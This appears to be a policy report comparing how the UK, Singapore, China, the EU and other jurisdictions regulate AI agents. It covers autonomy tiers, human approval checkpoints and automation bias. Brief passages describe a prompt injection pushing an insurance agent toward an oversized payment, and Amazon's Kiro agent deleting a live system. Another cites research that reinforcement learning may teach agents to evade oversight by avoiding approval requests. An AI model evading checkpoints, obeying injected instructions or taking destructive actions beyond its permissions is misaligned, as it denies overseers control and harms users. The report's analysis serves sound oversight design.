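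The DRCF members' 16 November letter to ministers comes closer to a set of demands on suppliers, but it is not a rule. The CMA's statement on Muse and the FCA's expectations, both published eight days later, contain more specific instructions for suppliers.

The regulators also talk to companies before problems arise. In October 2025, the DRCF launched a Thematic Innovation Hub to bring developers and regulators together earlier, with agents as its first subject (DRCF, 2026). The hub could help a small company that does not know which of the four regulators to ask. Informal advice does not give the company immunity, and it cannot settle a question that only Parliament or a court can answer.

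### Singapore's limits before an agent starts work

British regulators mostly start from what happens to the customer. IMDA's framework in Singapore starts earlier, when a company decides whether to use an agent and what to connect it to. It has four dimensions:

1. Assess the risks and limit them before deployment.
2. Make people meaningfully accountable.
3. Use technical controls and processes.
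4. Enable end users to act responsibly.

A company first considers how likely the agent is to make a mistake and how much harm would follow. This depends on factors such as how sensitive the data is, whether the agent can change records or only read them, and whether anyone can reverse its actions. The company can then reduce the risk by changing the agent's surroundings, without changing the model.

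A travel insurer in Singapore might want an agent to read claims, check them against policies and pay small amounts. IMDA recommends giving an agent only the tools and data it needs. This agent would need the claimant's policy but not the whole customer database, and it wouldn't need a web browser if all the evidence arrived with the claim.

The insurer can also restrict how the agent works. IMDA suggests fixed procedures for some tasks, so the insurer might make the agent check the policy dates, then the type of loss, then the receipts. This makes the agent less flexible but its mistakes easier to find. For riskier work, the insurer can run the agent in a sandbox and prepare a way to take it offline if it malfunctions.

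Each agent should have its own identity, linked to a person, a department or another agent that supervises it. If an insurer discovers that a payment was wrong, it can then find out which agent made it and on whose behalf. As a rule of thumb, people should not be able to give an agent more permissions than they have themselves. For example, a claims handler who may approve payments of up to S$2,000 could not set up an agent that approves payments of S$10,000.

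Limits like these work even when the model fails. If a prompt injection in a claim form makes the agent request a S$50,000 payment, a payment system with a S$2,000 limit will reject the request. Limits are much less useful against poor judgement, because the same agent could wrongly reject 1,000 valid claims without exceeding its permissions. IMDA therefore also recommends testing agents before launch, introducing them gradually and monitoring them afterwards.

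### Dividing responsibility in Singapore

The framework divides responsibility inside a company and along its supply chain. At the travel insurer, senior managers would decide which claims the agent may handle, and the product team would design and test the agent. Security staff would protect it from attack, and claims handlers would be responsible for using it properly. IMDA also recommends approval checkpoints for high-stakes or irreversible actions.

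The insurer would use contracts to set out what it expects from the model's developer, the agent's vendor and the suppliers of its tools. These contracts should cover matters such as security, performance and data protection. A large insurer can probably negotiate such terms. A small clinic that buys a standard scheduling agent may have to accept whatever the vendor offers, so its own choices about data and permissions matter more.

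End users also have a role, and what they need depends on how they encounter the agent. Customers should know what the agent can do, what data it uses and how to reach a person. Employees who work with it need training and need to keep enough of their old skills to notice its mistakes. For example, a claims handler who has not assessed a claim unaided for two years may miss errors in the agent's assessments.

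The framework is much more useful than the CMA's guidance to an engineer deciding what to connect an agent to, but the guidance is more useful to a customer because it describes enforceable duties.

### What voluntary status means in practice

Singapore's framework does not require companies to file anything or show an inspector that they have followed it. But a bank could require its vendors to follow it by contract, and a court deciding whether a company had been negligent might consider IMDA's recommendations. IMDA can also revise the framework faster than Parliament can amend a statute, and revised it within four months of the first version.

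Binding duties come from general law, such as the Personal Data Protection Act, which requires organisations to make reasonable security arrangements for personal data. If the travel insurer gave its agent access to every customer's medical claims and a prompt injection exposed them, the insurer could face a fine of up to S$1 million or, for larger companies, 10% of annual turnover in Singapore, whichever is higher. Giving the agent access it didn't need would be strong evidence against the insurer. Ignoring the framework's voluntary advice on permissions can therefore make a breach of binding law more likely and harder to excuse.

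Consumer law is weaker in Singapore than in the UK. Under the Consumer Protection (Fair Trading) Act, the competition and consumer regulator can ask a court to stop an unfair practice but cannot impose a fine. Customers can sue for up to S$30,000. Few people would go to court over a small refund, so a retailer whose agent wrongly refuses thousands of them has less to fear than it would in the UK.

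The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the financial regulator, proposed guidelines on AI risk management in November 2025 that expressly include agents. How well a firm follows guidelines can affect how the regulator assesses the firm's risk. Notices, by contrast, are binding, and those on technology risk and cyber hygiene apply to banks' systems in general. A bank that left an agent's administrator account unprotected could therefore breach a notice that isn't specific to AI.

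The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore consulted in October 2025 on an addendum about securing agents, to supplement its voluntary AI guidelines. Neither the addendum nor the proposed financial guidelines turns IMDA's framework into law. However, the Cybersecurity Act imposes binding duties, including audits and incident reports, on the owners of critical systems such as power and water networks. These duties still apply when an agent runs part of such a system.

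### Japan and Australia

Japan relies even more on cooperation. Its AI Promotion Act of 2025 lets the government investigate misuse and advise companies but does not impose fines. The AI Guidelines for Business, issued by Japan's economy and communications ministries, are voluntary. A Japanese deployer whose agent leaked customers' data would have to answer for it under Japan's privacy law.

Australia also relies mainly on existing law, as the government confirmed in its National AI Plan of December 2025. A case against Trivago, a hotel comparison site, suggests how that law could apply to agents. Trivago told Australians that it would help them find the cheapest rates, but its algorithm gave significant weight to how much booking sites paid it. In 2022 the Federal Court ordered it to pay A$44.7 million for misleading consumers. Trivago's system only ranked offers, and customers made the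 bookings themselves. An agent that ranked offers the same way and then paid for one would give the customer even less chance to notice the bias.

### What a deployer could be penalised for

The table lists the main penalties. All of them require a breach of general law, so none applies merely because a company gave its agent too much autonomy.

| Country | Conduct by or through an agent | Possible consequence |
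|---|---|---|
| UK | Misleading consumers or denying their rights | Fine of up to 10% of worldwide turnover, and possibly compensation |
| UK | Unlawful use of personal data | Fine of up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| UK | Regulated financial services without authorisation | Criminal prosecution; contracts may be unenforceable |
| Singapore | Failing to protect personal data | Fine of up to S$1 million or, for larger companies, 10% of turnover in Singapore |
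| Singapore | Unfair treatment of consumers | Court order to stop; customers' claims of up to S$30,000 |
| Singapore | Ignoring IMDA's framework | None by itself |
| Japan | Ignoring the AI Guidelines for Business | None by itself |
| Australia | Misleading consumers | Court penalties, as in the Trivago case |

Following official advice does not protect a deployer from these penalties. The shoe shop could test its agent thoroughly, review its conversations every week and still owe refunds to customers the agent wrongly turned away. These precautions would help the shop find the mistake sooner, and a regulator might impose a smaller fine or none because of them.

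## Do any rules grade agents by how much autonomy they have?

Several schemes sort agents, or their decisions, by autonomy, but none of them changes a company's legal duties when an agent moves up a tier. China's Opinions divide decisions into three kinds without explaining how to sort them, and British regulators describe five levels in a paper that is not policy. Singapore treats autonomy as one risk factor among several, while the EU classifies systems by their use. A phone assistant that renews car insurance, for example, is hard to classify consistently, partly because the schemes measure different things.

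### China's three kinds of decision

Item 6 of the Implementation Opinions grades decisions, so an agent can make more than one kind in a single errand. In the translation by Geopolitechs, the three kinds are:

- decisions reserved exclusively for the user
- decisions that need the user's authorisation
- decisions that the agent may take autonomously

Users keep the right to know what an agent does autonomously and to have the final say over it. The agent must also stay within what the user has authorised.

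Item 6 calls for clear boundaries between the three kinds but gives no criteria for drawing them. In the insurance errand, the assistant seems free to read the old policy without asking, while paying seems to need authorisation. But it is unclear whether the driver's instruction to renew for less than £600 already authorises payment, or whether the assistant needs new authorisation once it has chosen a policy. Item 6 also doesn't answer similar questions raised by Geopolitechs about whether an agent may delete files, email customers or submit government forms by itself.

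The final say is also worth little if it comes too late. The driver can keep personal data from a comparison site only if the assistant says which site it has chosen before sending the data. A sensible way to apply item 6 would therefore be to let agents decide alone mainly where the user can still undo the result.

The Opinions carry no penalties of their own, so a company does not break the law merely by putting a decision in the wrong group. If its agent exceeds the user's authorisation, the company may breach contract or data protection law, but those laws apply regardless of how the company grouped the decision.

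### The UK's five levels

The DRCF paper of March 2026 grades whole services instead of single decisions. It describes five levels:

1. A tool does only what the user asks in the moment, such as summarising a document. It has no memory and takes no outside action.
2. An assistant plans a few steps and uses approved tools such as a calendar, but leaves it to the user to carry out what it proposes.
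3. An operator completes a limited workflow once the user authorises it. It copes with routine exceptions and reports back.
4. A collaborator starts and coordinates work without constant prompts, but needs human approval for high-impact decisions.
5. An autonomous actor makes decisions, manages resources and improves itself with little human help.

Despite its name, the phone assistant is an operator on this scale, because the driver authorises the renewal once and the software does the rest. If it also noticed that the policy was about to expire and started the renewal unprompted, it would show more initiative than an operator. A collaborator takes that kind of initiative too, but it asks before a high-impact decision. This assistant would pay without asking, so it would have less supervision than a collaborator, though it would still be far from improving itself.

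The assistant is hard to assign to a level because the levels combine qualities that engineers can vary separately, including initiative, memory, skill and supervision. For example, a very capable agent might ask permission far more often than a simple one.

In March the DRCF considered the top two levels largely theoretical, but that view is already outdated. Companies now sell coding agents that plan and carry out hours of work and stop only for important approvals, which fits the description of a collaborator fairly well. Their arrival triggered no new British duties because the levels have no legal effect.

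The DRCF paper cites an academic scale, *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), by Feng, McDonald and Zhang of the University of Washington. Their five levels depend on the role left to the user:

1. As an operator, the user directs the work and the agent helps on request.
2. As a collaborator, the user shares the planning and the work with the agent.
3. As a consultant, the user gives advice and preferences while the agent leads.
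4. As an approver, the user steps in only for risky or previously specified actions, or when the agent is stuck.
5. As an observer, the user can watch the agent and stop it, but is not otherwise involved.

The driver is an observer if the assistant completes the renewal alone, and an approver if it asks before paying. This scale is easier to apply than the British one because it has a single criterion. On the British scale, an "operator" is an agent that does a whole job by itself, whereas on the academic scale it is a person who keeps control of the job. A contract that uses the term "operator-level" should therefore specify which scale it refers to.

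### Grades for devices and steps for payments

China also grades consumer devices. On 8 May 2026, the day the Opinions came out, three government departments published a series of standards that grade AI phones, computers, televisions and other products from L1 to L4. Only the first three grades are fully defined so far, according to *AI Terminal Intelligence Grading Standards Published for Consumer Products* by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards.

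The technology outlet Leitech describes what the grades require. An L1 device responds to preset commands. An L2 device can use tools but needs precise instructions. An L3 device can interpret a complicated request, ask for clarification, split the task into steps, use several tools and remember earlier exchanges. L4 will cover devices that work together on their own initiative.

These grades measure intelligence, which overlaps with autonomy but is not the same. An L3 phone should be able to plan an insurance renewal, but its grade does not indicate whether it will ask the user before paying. Leitech reports that an early industry proposal included an L5 grade for devices that pay and place orders without the user's confirmation, but that the final standard left it out. Omitting L5 does not by itself stop a manufacturer from offering that function on an L3 phone.

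Caixin's *China Issues First Level 3 Certifications Under AI Device Grading System* (2026) reports that 66 devices from 17 companies received the first L3 certifications in July. Leitech counts 41 computers and 11 phones among them. The standard is technical guidance, so a phone can go on sale without a grade, though it still needs a network access licence.

A high grade may still be worth money. According to Xinhua, the industry ministry plans to use the standard in China's 2026 trade-in policy and to draw up a catalogue of AI devices. SESEC expects the standard to informally influence which products succeed, through the catalogue and trials with leading companies.

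Payments have a simpler scale, though it comes from an analyst and not a regulator. In Yicai Global's *China’s Payment, Clearing Association Issues Pact to Prevent Risks From Agentic Payments* (2026), Wang Pengbo of Broadcom Consulting describes three steps in the development of agent payments:

1. The agent assists with a payment.
2. The agent starts a payment under preset conditions.
3. The agent starts a payment under generalised conditions.

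Wang thinks most applications are still at the first step. The insurance assistant has reached the second if the price limit counts as a preset condition. If the driver had said only "sort out my insurance", it would be closer to the third. The boundary between the second and third steps is unclear because a price limit still lets the assistant choose the insurer and cover.

Wang's steps have no legal effect. The payment association's convention requires its members to manage agent payments in tiers, define the limits of an agent's authorisation, and agree with users who is liable for what. Of these schemes, it comes closest to attaching duties to tiers, but it is self-regulation and covers only payments.

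### Where autonomy is one factor or none

Singapore's IMDA framework makes autonomy part of a company's wider risk assessment and does not assign agents to levels. The insurance assistant would raise concern because it chooses its own steps, handles a claims history and spends money. Two companies might reasonably assess the same assistant differently. This would be a serious problem if their duties depended on the result, but the framework is voluntary.

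The EU's AI Act grades systems by use, so an approval checkpoint does not by itself take a recruitment agent out of the high-risk class. Autonomy matters more when the European Commission designates models as having systemic risk.

Data protection law in the EU and the UK has a cruder binding test, which covers one decision at a time and has only two outcomes. Extra safeguards apply to certain significant decisions an organisation makes about a person solely by automated means. The test could apply to an insurer whose agent refuses someone cover without meaningful human involvement. It fits the driver's own assistant less well, because the assistant chooses for the driver, on the driver's instructions.

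The table assumes that the assistant completes the renewal without asking the driver again.

| Scheme | What it grades | Where the insurance assistant falls | Legal effect of the grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| China: Opinions, item 6 | Each decision | Mixed; payment probably needs authorisation | None by itself |
| UK: five levels | The whole service | Operator | None |
| Feng, McDonald and Zhang | The user's role | The driver is an observer | None |
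| China: device grades | The device's abilities | Probably L3 for the phone | None; may affect subsidies |
| Wang's payment steps | How a payment starts | Preset conditions | None |
| Singapore: IMDA framework | Overall risk | No level; autonomy adds to the risk | None |
| EU: AI Act | Intended use | Probably not high-risk, depending on the marketing | Binding duties, based on use |

Now suppose the driver turns on a setting called "ask before paying". On the academic scale, the driver moves from observer to approver. On the British scale, the assistant falls somewhere between the "assistant" and "operator" levels, because it still carries out most of the errand. The phone's device grade and the EU classification stay the same, even though the driver has gained control over the most expensive step.

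### The case for tiers

Supporters of tiers want duties to match how much people delegate to an agent. Ashurst's *DRCF*, a law firm briefing on the British paper, argues that the regulatory implications grow with autonomy. It contrasts a tool that summarises a document with an agent that processes expense claims, triggers payments and shares personal data. Requiring the same tests and records for both would make little sense.

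The example is persuasive, but autonomy only partly explains why the expenses agent needs stronger security than the summarising tool. The agent can also move money and share data, which the tool cannot. It would still need stronger security if it had to ask before each payment, because an attacker could still try to steal the data it handles.

Companies have asked for something similar. The DRCF consulted firms through its Thematic Innovation Hub and published the main points on 10 April 2026. Firms wanted regulators to look at what a system does and how much autonomy it has, then set duties that suit the risk, rather than divide products into "agentic" and "not agentic". An agent for consumers might need different rules from one for businesses, and a financial agent different rules from a general office assistant.

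Firms would benefit from this approach because it would spare their simpler products the strictest duties. Their objection to a yes-or-no label is still sound, since such a label could subject an agent that books meeting rooms to the same rules as one that manages a pension. But the firms asked for duties that depend on both autonomy and context, so a scale based on autonomy alone would not give them what they wanted.

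A shared vocabulary would also help buyers. A hospital that wants a scheduling agent could ask every vendor for one that proposes appointments but never changes them. Now, each vendor can use words like "assistant" and "autonomous" as it likes. Even a voluntary scale would make products easier to compare if everyone used the same one.

Binding rules can use levels of automation, as in driving. At Level 2, a car can steer and control its speed while the driver supervises. Xinhua's *China seeks public opinion on national standard for L2 driver assistance systems* (2026) reports that China's industry ministry consulted in April 2026 on a mandatory safety standard for Level 2 systems, which stresses that drivers must stay actively engaged. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an online list, now includes the standard as GB 47955-2026.

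Autonomy levels suit cars better than agents because driving is one task and the manufacturer largely decides how much of it the car can do. A general-purpose agent might summarise a letter, buy insurance and delete a folder within an hour, with different supervision for each task.

### Autonomy can change during a task

Suppose the driver starts the renewal with every approval switched on. The assistant asks before opening the old policy, visiting a comparison site or sending any data. After the third question, the driver taps "always allow". The assistant has now moved from the second British level to the third partway through the errand, with no change to the model or the product.

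A regulator could grade an agent by the highest level of autonomy its settings allow. This would stop a company from testing an agent at a low level of autonomy and selling it at a higher one. It would also put nearly every capable agent in the top tiers, including those whose users always leave approval prompts on. Feng, McDonald and Zhang propose a more flexible approach, in which an outside body issues a certificate that sets the maximum autonomy for a particular agent in a particular environment. The certificate would be useful only if the software enforced that maximum and the issuer reviewed the certificate when the agent's tools changed.

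Firms told the DRCF that what a user has authorised and intended can become unclear when an agent keeps working after the first instruction. They suggested that permission should expire when the job is finished, for example when a mortgage-finding agent has secured a mortgage. Without an expiry, the insurance assistant might find a cheaper policy a month later and switch the driver to it, though the driver may have thought the job was over. The assistant's level of autonomy would be the same in both months.

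### A low tier can still be dangerous

A scale that measures only autonomy misses the risk that comes from an agent's permissions. For example, a payroll agent that follows a fixed script might make a £50,000 mistake once in 1,000 runs, an average loss of £50 a run. A shopping agent that chooses freely might make a £10 mistake once in 20 purchases, an average loss of 50p a purchase. An autonomy scale would rank the shopping agent higher, although the payroll agent's average loss is 100 times as large.

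These figures are invented. In practice, autonomy and permissions often grow together because an agent needs more access to do more by itself. Autonomy may therefore be a reasonable first guess at risk, but it is a poor basis for exempting an agent from security or testing duties.

### Which way firms would label themselves

If higher tiers brought stricter duties, companies would have a reason to claim a lower one. A vendor could describe its recruitment agent as an assistant because a manager has to click "confirm", even if one click rejects 200 applicants. None of the agent schemes attaches legal duties to a tier, so there is no record yet of how often companies would do this.

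The regulation of automated driving offers a cautionary example. Tesla sold a feature called "Full Self-Driving" while telling California's motor vehicle department that it was a Level 2 system, a classification that kept it outside the state's permit and reporting rules for autonomous vehicles. Tesla had a reasonable argument for this classification, since drivers had to supervise the car, but its marketing suggested much more autonomy.

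China's device grades give manufacturers a reason to seek a high grade, because it helps to sell the product. Leitech expects shops and online platforms to favour L3 devices over L2 ones. Lenovo accounts for 37 of the 41 certified computers. If China later imposed stricter duties on L3 devices, manufacturers might argue that their products belonged in L2.

Outside testing would reduce this problem but not remove it, because the tester would still choose which settings and tasks to examine. Grading each decision, as item 6 does, avoids some of the difficulty, because a £600 payment is the same action whether the vendor calls its product an assistant or an autonomous actor, and whether or not the driver has turned off approvals for other steps. Regulators would still need criteria for sorting decisions, and the obvious ones, such as the amount at stake and whether the user can reverse the action,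 measure the action's consequences rather than the agent's autonomy.

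## When must a human approve an agent's action?

Very few rules require a person to approve an agent's action before it happens. The clearest binding ones are in payment law, which often requires the payer to confirm a purchase, and in a narrow clause of the EU's AI Act on biometric identification. China's policy promises users the final decision but doesn't specify when they get to make it. Singapore recommends approval checkpoints, the EU will require that people can stop a high-risk system, and UK data protection law mainly offers human review afterwards. Where checkpoints exist, people often approve too readily, and many of an agent's mistakes may happen in steps that need no approval.

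### Approval, interruption and review

In the insurance errand, a checkpoint before payment would require the assistant to show the driver the chosen policy and wait for an answer. A power to interrupt would let the driver press "stop" while the assistant works. With review afterwards, the driver would read the new policy and cancel it if it is unsuitable.

If the driver is asleep, a checkpoint stops the assistant from buying anything, although the old policy might expire overnight. With only a stop button, the assistant carries on because nobody is there to press it. With review afterwards, the driver finds out in the morning, when it may be too late to get back a claims history that the assistant sent to a comparison site.

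Approval also takes a person's time for every request, even when nothing is wrong. Someone who reviews actions afterwards can check only a sample, which takes much less time but misses most mistakes.

### China's final say

Item 6 of China's Implementation Opinions divides decisions into three kinds and gives users a right to know and a right to decide. The two English translations differ on what these rights cover. In Geopolitechs' version, users keep "ultimate decision-making authority" over an agent's autonomous *actions*, while in Coinlive's (2026), they have the final say over its autonomous *decision-making*. A right over decisions suggests that the driver could overrule the choice of insurer before the assistant buys anything, whereas a notification and a cancel button afterwards might satisfy a right over actions.

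The most sensible reading of both versions is that the user has a veto. The agent may go ahead, but it must first tell the user and leave a real chance to object. For example, the assistant could announce that it will cancel the old policy at noon tomorrow unless the driver says no. Neither version can mean that the user must approve everything, because then no decision would be autonomous.

Item 6 more clearly requires an agent to stay within its authorisation, which would rule out even an overspend that the driver would have accepted if asked. Item 10 adds that people and machines should together review, intercept and block risky behaviour, but it is meant to prevent systemic security risks, not one driver's bad purchase.

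A breach of item 6 carries no penalty by itself, but the phone licence's compatibility test could give it some force for preinstalled agents.

### Singapore's suggested checkpoints

Singapore's framework is much more specific about when to ask, although it is voluntary. IMDA suggests four kinds of checkpoint:

- **High-stakes actions**, such as editing sensitive data or making a final medical or legal decision.
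- **Irreversible actions**, such as permanently deleting data, sending messages or making payments.
- **Unusual behaviour**, such as opening a database outside the agent's normal work, or choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median.
- **Limits set by the user**, such as approval for purchases above a certain amount.

Applied literally, the second kind would require a customer service agent to get approval before every reply, because a sent message can't be taken back. But IMDA offers these as examples of what checkpoints can include, so a company has to choose among them.

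It also recommends that approval requests be short and make the risk clear. A reviewer can accept or reject access to a database, but may do better to edit a complicated plan. For high-risk actions, a company can require a written reason before the reviewer approves or rejects. The system should refuse by default if the reviewer is unreachable or no approval policy covers the action.

One of the framework's case studies shows how approvals can last longer than a single action. Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, reads files without asking. Approval to edit files lasts for one session, while approval for a type of system command can be permanent within a project. If a later command resembles an approved one but looks suspicious, the software can ask again. This safeguard is useful because a permanent approval covers commands the person has never seen.

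Finance may need a different design. On 3 July 2026, the Monetary Authority of Singapore and a group of financial and technology companies published the framework Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR). It is based on the premise that financial agents increasingly work too fast for people to intervene, according to Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* (2026). SAFR therefore proposes checking each action against preset limits before the agent carries it out. It also covers when to bring in a person, as WongPartnership's *MAS publishes industry white paper on safeguards for AI agents* explains.

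SAFR has very little legal weight. It is neither regulatory guidance nor a statement of what supervisors expect, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026). But Singapore may become stricter. CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026) reports that the digital development minister, Josephine Teo, said in October that the government was studying stronger safeguards for high-risk uses.

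### Article 14 and the stop button

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will be binding, but only for high-risk systems, and from December 2027 at the earliest. Providers must design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
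- stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

Under Article 26, the deployer must give this job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

None of this expressly requires approval before an ordinary action. A recruitment agent, for example, might rank 500 applicants and invite 20 to interview before anyone looks at the list. But oversight must also match the system's risks, autonomy and context. A provider could conclude that its agent needs human approval before sending any rejections, and a regulator could criticise a provider that didn't require it.

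For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist, Article 14 does require at least two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The rule has an exception for policing, migration and border control where the law considers two checks disproportionate.

Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* that the stop button suits fast agents poorly. An agent that places orders or executes transactions may finish before anyone can react, and there may be no safe state to return to. They also criticise the Act for treating oversight mainly as a matter of human attention, when it depends on technical tools such as anomaly detection and automated logging.

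The first point is strong. The second is slightly unfair, because Article 14 calls for built-in measures where technically feasible, and the Act has a separate logging duty. Engineers can also create a safe state in some cases by reordering the steps. If the insurance assistant buys the new policy before it cancels the old one, the driver can press "stop" at any point and still be insured, at worst paying for two policies for a while.

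A checkpoint also fails if the agent's permissions let the agent bypass it. Gardhouse and Oueslati cite a December 2025 incident in which Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, deleted a live system and caused a 13-hour outage. Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls, not the AI. Whichever was at fault, the remedy is to make such deletions technically impossible without approval.

Nannini and colleagues also warn that reinforcement learning could teach agents to evade oversight. If training rewards finished tasks and approval requests delay completion, a model may learn to prefer routes that trigger no request. The software that executes tool calls should therefore enforce the checkpoint, rather than relying on the model to request approval.

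South Korea's AI Basic Act requires human supervision of high-impact AI, but not approval of each action.

### The UK's right to a human review

UK data protection law mainly regulates automated decisions after they are made. Until February 2026, an organisation could make a significant decision about someone solely by automated means only if a contract required it, a law authorised it or the person explicitly consented. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 now generally allows such decisions, with tighter limits where they use sensitive information such as health data.

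In return, the organisation must tell people about such decisions and let them make their case, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Gray and Lethaby (2026) summarise the ICO's draft guidance, which was open for consultation until 29 May. Under the draft, these duties apply when a system makes a decision about a person, the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect, and there is no meaningful human involvement.

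Suppose an insurer's agent refuses to cover a driver because of an old claim. The driver can ask for a person to review the refusal. Under the draft guidance, that reviewer needs suitable training, an understanding of the system's limits and the authority to change the result. But the insurer didn't have to involve a person before the refusal, and the driver may be without cover while waiting for the review.

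The insurer can avoid these particular safeguards by having a person take a meaningful part in the original decision. In effect, the law lets it choose between human judgement before the decision and human review after it. An employee who clicks "confirm" without reading the refusals isn't taking a meaningful part, so the insurer would still owe its customers the safeguards.

The EU's equivalent rule is stricter because it is still a ban with exceptions. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in the SCHUFA case that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. A human's formal sign-off does not necessarily change that. California's privacy rules take a similar approach and apply to significant automated decisions from 1 January 2027. Under these rules, a human counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it and have the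 authority to change the decision.

British consumer law has no equivalent right to a human decision. Gray and Lethaby describe a human in the loop as a CMA requirement, but it comes from the CMA's non-binding guidance.

### When a payment needs a person

Payment law comes closest to a general rule that a person must approve an agent's action, although it was written to prevent fraud. Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, a bank must normally apply strong customer authentication when a customer starts an electronic payment. This requires two of three factors: something the customer knows (such as a password), something they have (such as a phone), and something they are (such as a fingerprint). The UK kept similar rules after leaving the EU.

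For online payments, the authentication must also be tied to a specific amount and payee. If the assistant asks the driver to confirm £548 to one insurer and then tries to pay £590 to another, the first confirmation does not cover the second payment. The bank enforces this approval step, so it works even if the model has misread its instructions or a prompt injection has taken control of it.

The exemptions are important for agents, though. In the EU, a bank can skip authentication for online payments of up to €30, until the customer has made five of them or spent €100 since the last check. It can also skip it for payees on the customer's trusted list, for repeated payments of the same amount to the same payee, and for some larger payments if its fraud rate is low enough. Payments that a merchant starts under a mandate, such as a variable phone bill, generally need authentication only when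 the customer sets up the mandate. An agent service that uses such mandates could make many purchases after one human confirmation.

The rules also treat whoever holds the phone and knows the password as the customer. An assistant that can read text messages and fill in saved passwords might be able to pass both checks without the customer. A fingerprint is harder for software to supply, so it is better evidence that the driver was there.

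The bank's confirmation screen shows the price and the insurer, but not that the policy excludes commuting. Having the driver confirm the insurer and the price is enough to stop many thefts, but even a careful driver could still approve an unsuitable policy.

India's central bank requires customers to approve recurring card payments and lets them veto individual charges. The customer authenticates when setting up the payments, and the customer's bank must then notify them at least 24 hours before each charge so they can stop it. The 24-hour wait would suit an annual insurance renewal, but not a purchase an agent must make quickly, such as the last seat on a train.

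| Rule | What a person must or can do | When | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| China: Opinions, item 6 | Know about and finally decide on an agent's autonomous decisions | Not specified | Policy guidelines |
| Singapore: IMDA framework | Approve high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions | Before | Voluntary guidance |
| Singapore: SAFR | Step in when preset conditions call for it | Mainly before | Industry paper; not regulatory guidance |
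| EU: AI Act, Article 14 | Override, reverse or stop a high-risk system | During or after | Statute; duties from December 2027 |
| EU: AI Act, biometric identification | Confirm a match, by two people separately | Before | Same, with exceptions |
| UK: automated decisions | Obtain human intervention and contest the result | After | Statute |
| EU and UK: payment authentication | Confirm the amount and payee | Before | Binding, with many exemptions |
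| South Korea: AI Basic Act | Supervise high-impact AI | Not specified | Statute; fines mostly deferred |

### Do people check what they approve?

All of these rules depend on people noticing mistakes. MDDI defines automation bias as the tendency to over-trust an automated system that has performed reliably. This bias makes reliable agents hard to supervise, because a reviewer who has seen 300 correct requests has good reason to expect the next one to be correct.

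Training doesn't remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a course on using AI. Each worked through six written cases with advice from a chatbot. For half of the doctors, the researchers put errors into the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73% on average for diagnostic reasoning, while the others scored 85%.

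Experienced reviewers catch more of an AI's errors, but perhaps not as many as one would hope. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The most experienced radiologists chose the correct category 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%.

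People are also less likely to reject an AI's suggestion when rejecting it takes more work. In an experiment with 2,784 people, *Bias in the Loop* (Beck and colleagues, 2025) found that participants accepted more wrong AI suggestions if they had to correct the errors they flagged. A company that asks reviewers for a written reason when they reject an action should therefore also ask for one when they approve it, as IMDA's wording allows.

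These studies are about judging information, and approving an agent's actions might differ. People may pay more attention to a request to delete a folder than to a suggested diagnosis, because the consequences are immediate. But the participants knew they were in a study and had a limited number of cases, whereas an office worker might face requests all day for months.

The best figures on agents themselves come from Anthropic, which reported in March 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of permission requests. This high rate doesn't prove that users are rubber-stamping requests, because careful reviewers would also approve 93% if 93% of the requests were fine.

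The same is true of one of IMDA's warning signs, a low rate of rejected or modified actions. Its other suggested measure, response time, is more informative, because nobody can properly read a 30-line command in two seconds. A company could learn more by planting wrong requests that cannot do damage and counting how many its reviewers catch. Airports already do this by inserting fake images of weapons into baggage scans.

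Many users stop approving actions individually. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code let it approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something looks wrong.

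That may be a sensible way to write software, because programmers can usually restore an earlier version of their code, but it is much less suitable for payments or emails. The data also come from a single company and mostly cover one type of work. They do not directly measure how often people click "approve" without reading, or whether those who interrupt do so in time.

### A day with fifty agents

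Suppose a company runs 50 agents, each making 400 tool calls a day, and 5% of the calls need approval. These numbers are invented to illustrate how the workload and the errors add up.

1. The agents make 50 × 400 = 20,000 calls, so reviewers receive 1,000 requests.
2. At 30 seconds each, the requests take 8 hours and 20 minutes, which is more than a full working day for one person without a break.
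3. If 1% of the requests are wrong, there are 10 bad ones. Reviewers who catch 80% stop eight and let two through.
4. The other 19,000 calls go ahead without review. If 0.1% of them are wrong, that adds 19 errors.

The company ends the day with 21 errors, and reviewers had no chance to stop 19 of them. Requiring approval for more calls is a poor remedy. In the table, the additional 1,000 requests come from calls with the lower error rate of 0.1%.

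| Approach | Requests | Reviewing time | Errors stopped | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 0 | None | 0 | 29 |
| 5% of calls, 80% caught | 1,000 | 8 h 20 min | 8 | 21 |
| 5% of calls, 5 seconds each, 30% caught | 1,000 | 1 h 23 min | 3 | 26 |
| 10% of calls, 80% caught | 2,000 | 16 h 40 min | 8.8 | 20.2 |

Doubling the number of approval requests takes another full day's work and stops, on average, less than one more error. If the extra work also tires the reviewers so that they catch only 70% of errors, they stop 7.7, fewer than before. Requiring more approvals can therefore make an agent less safe.

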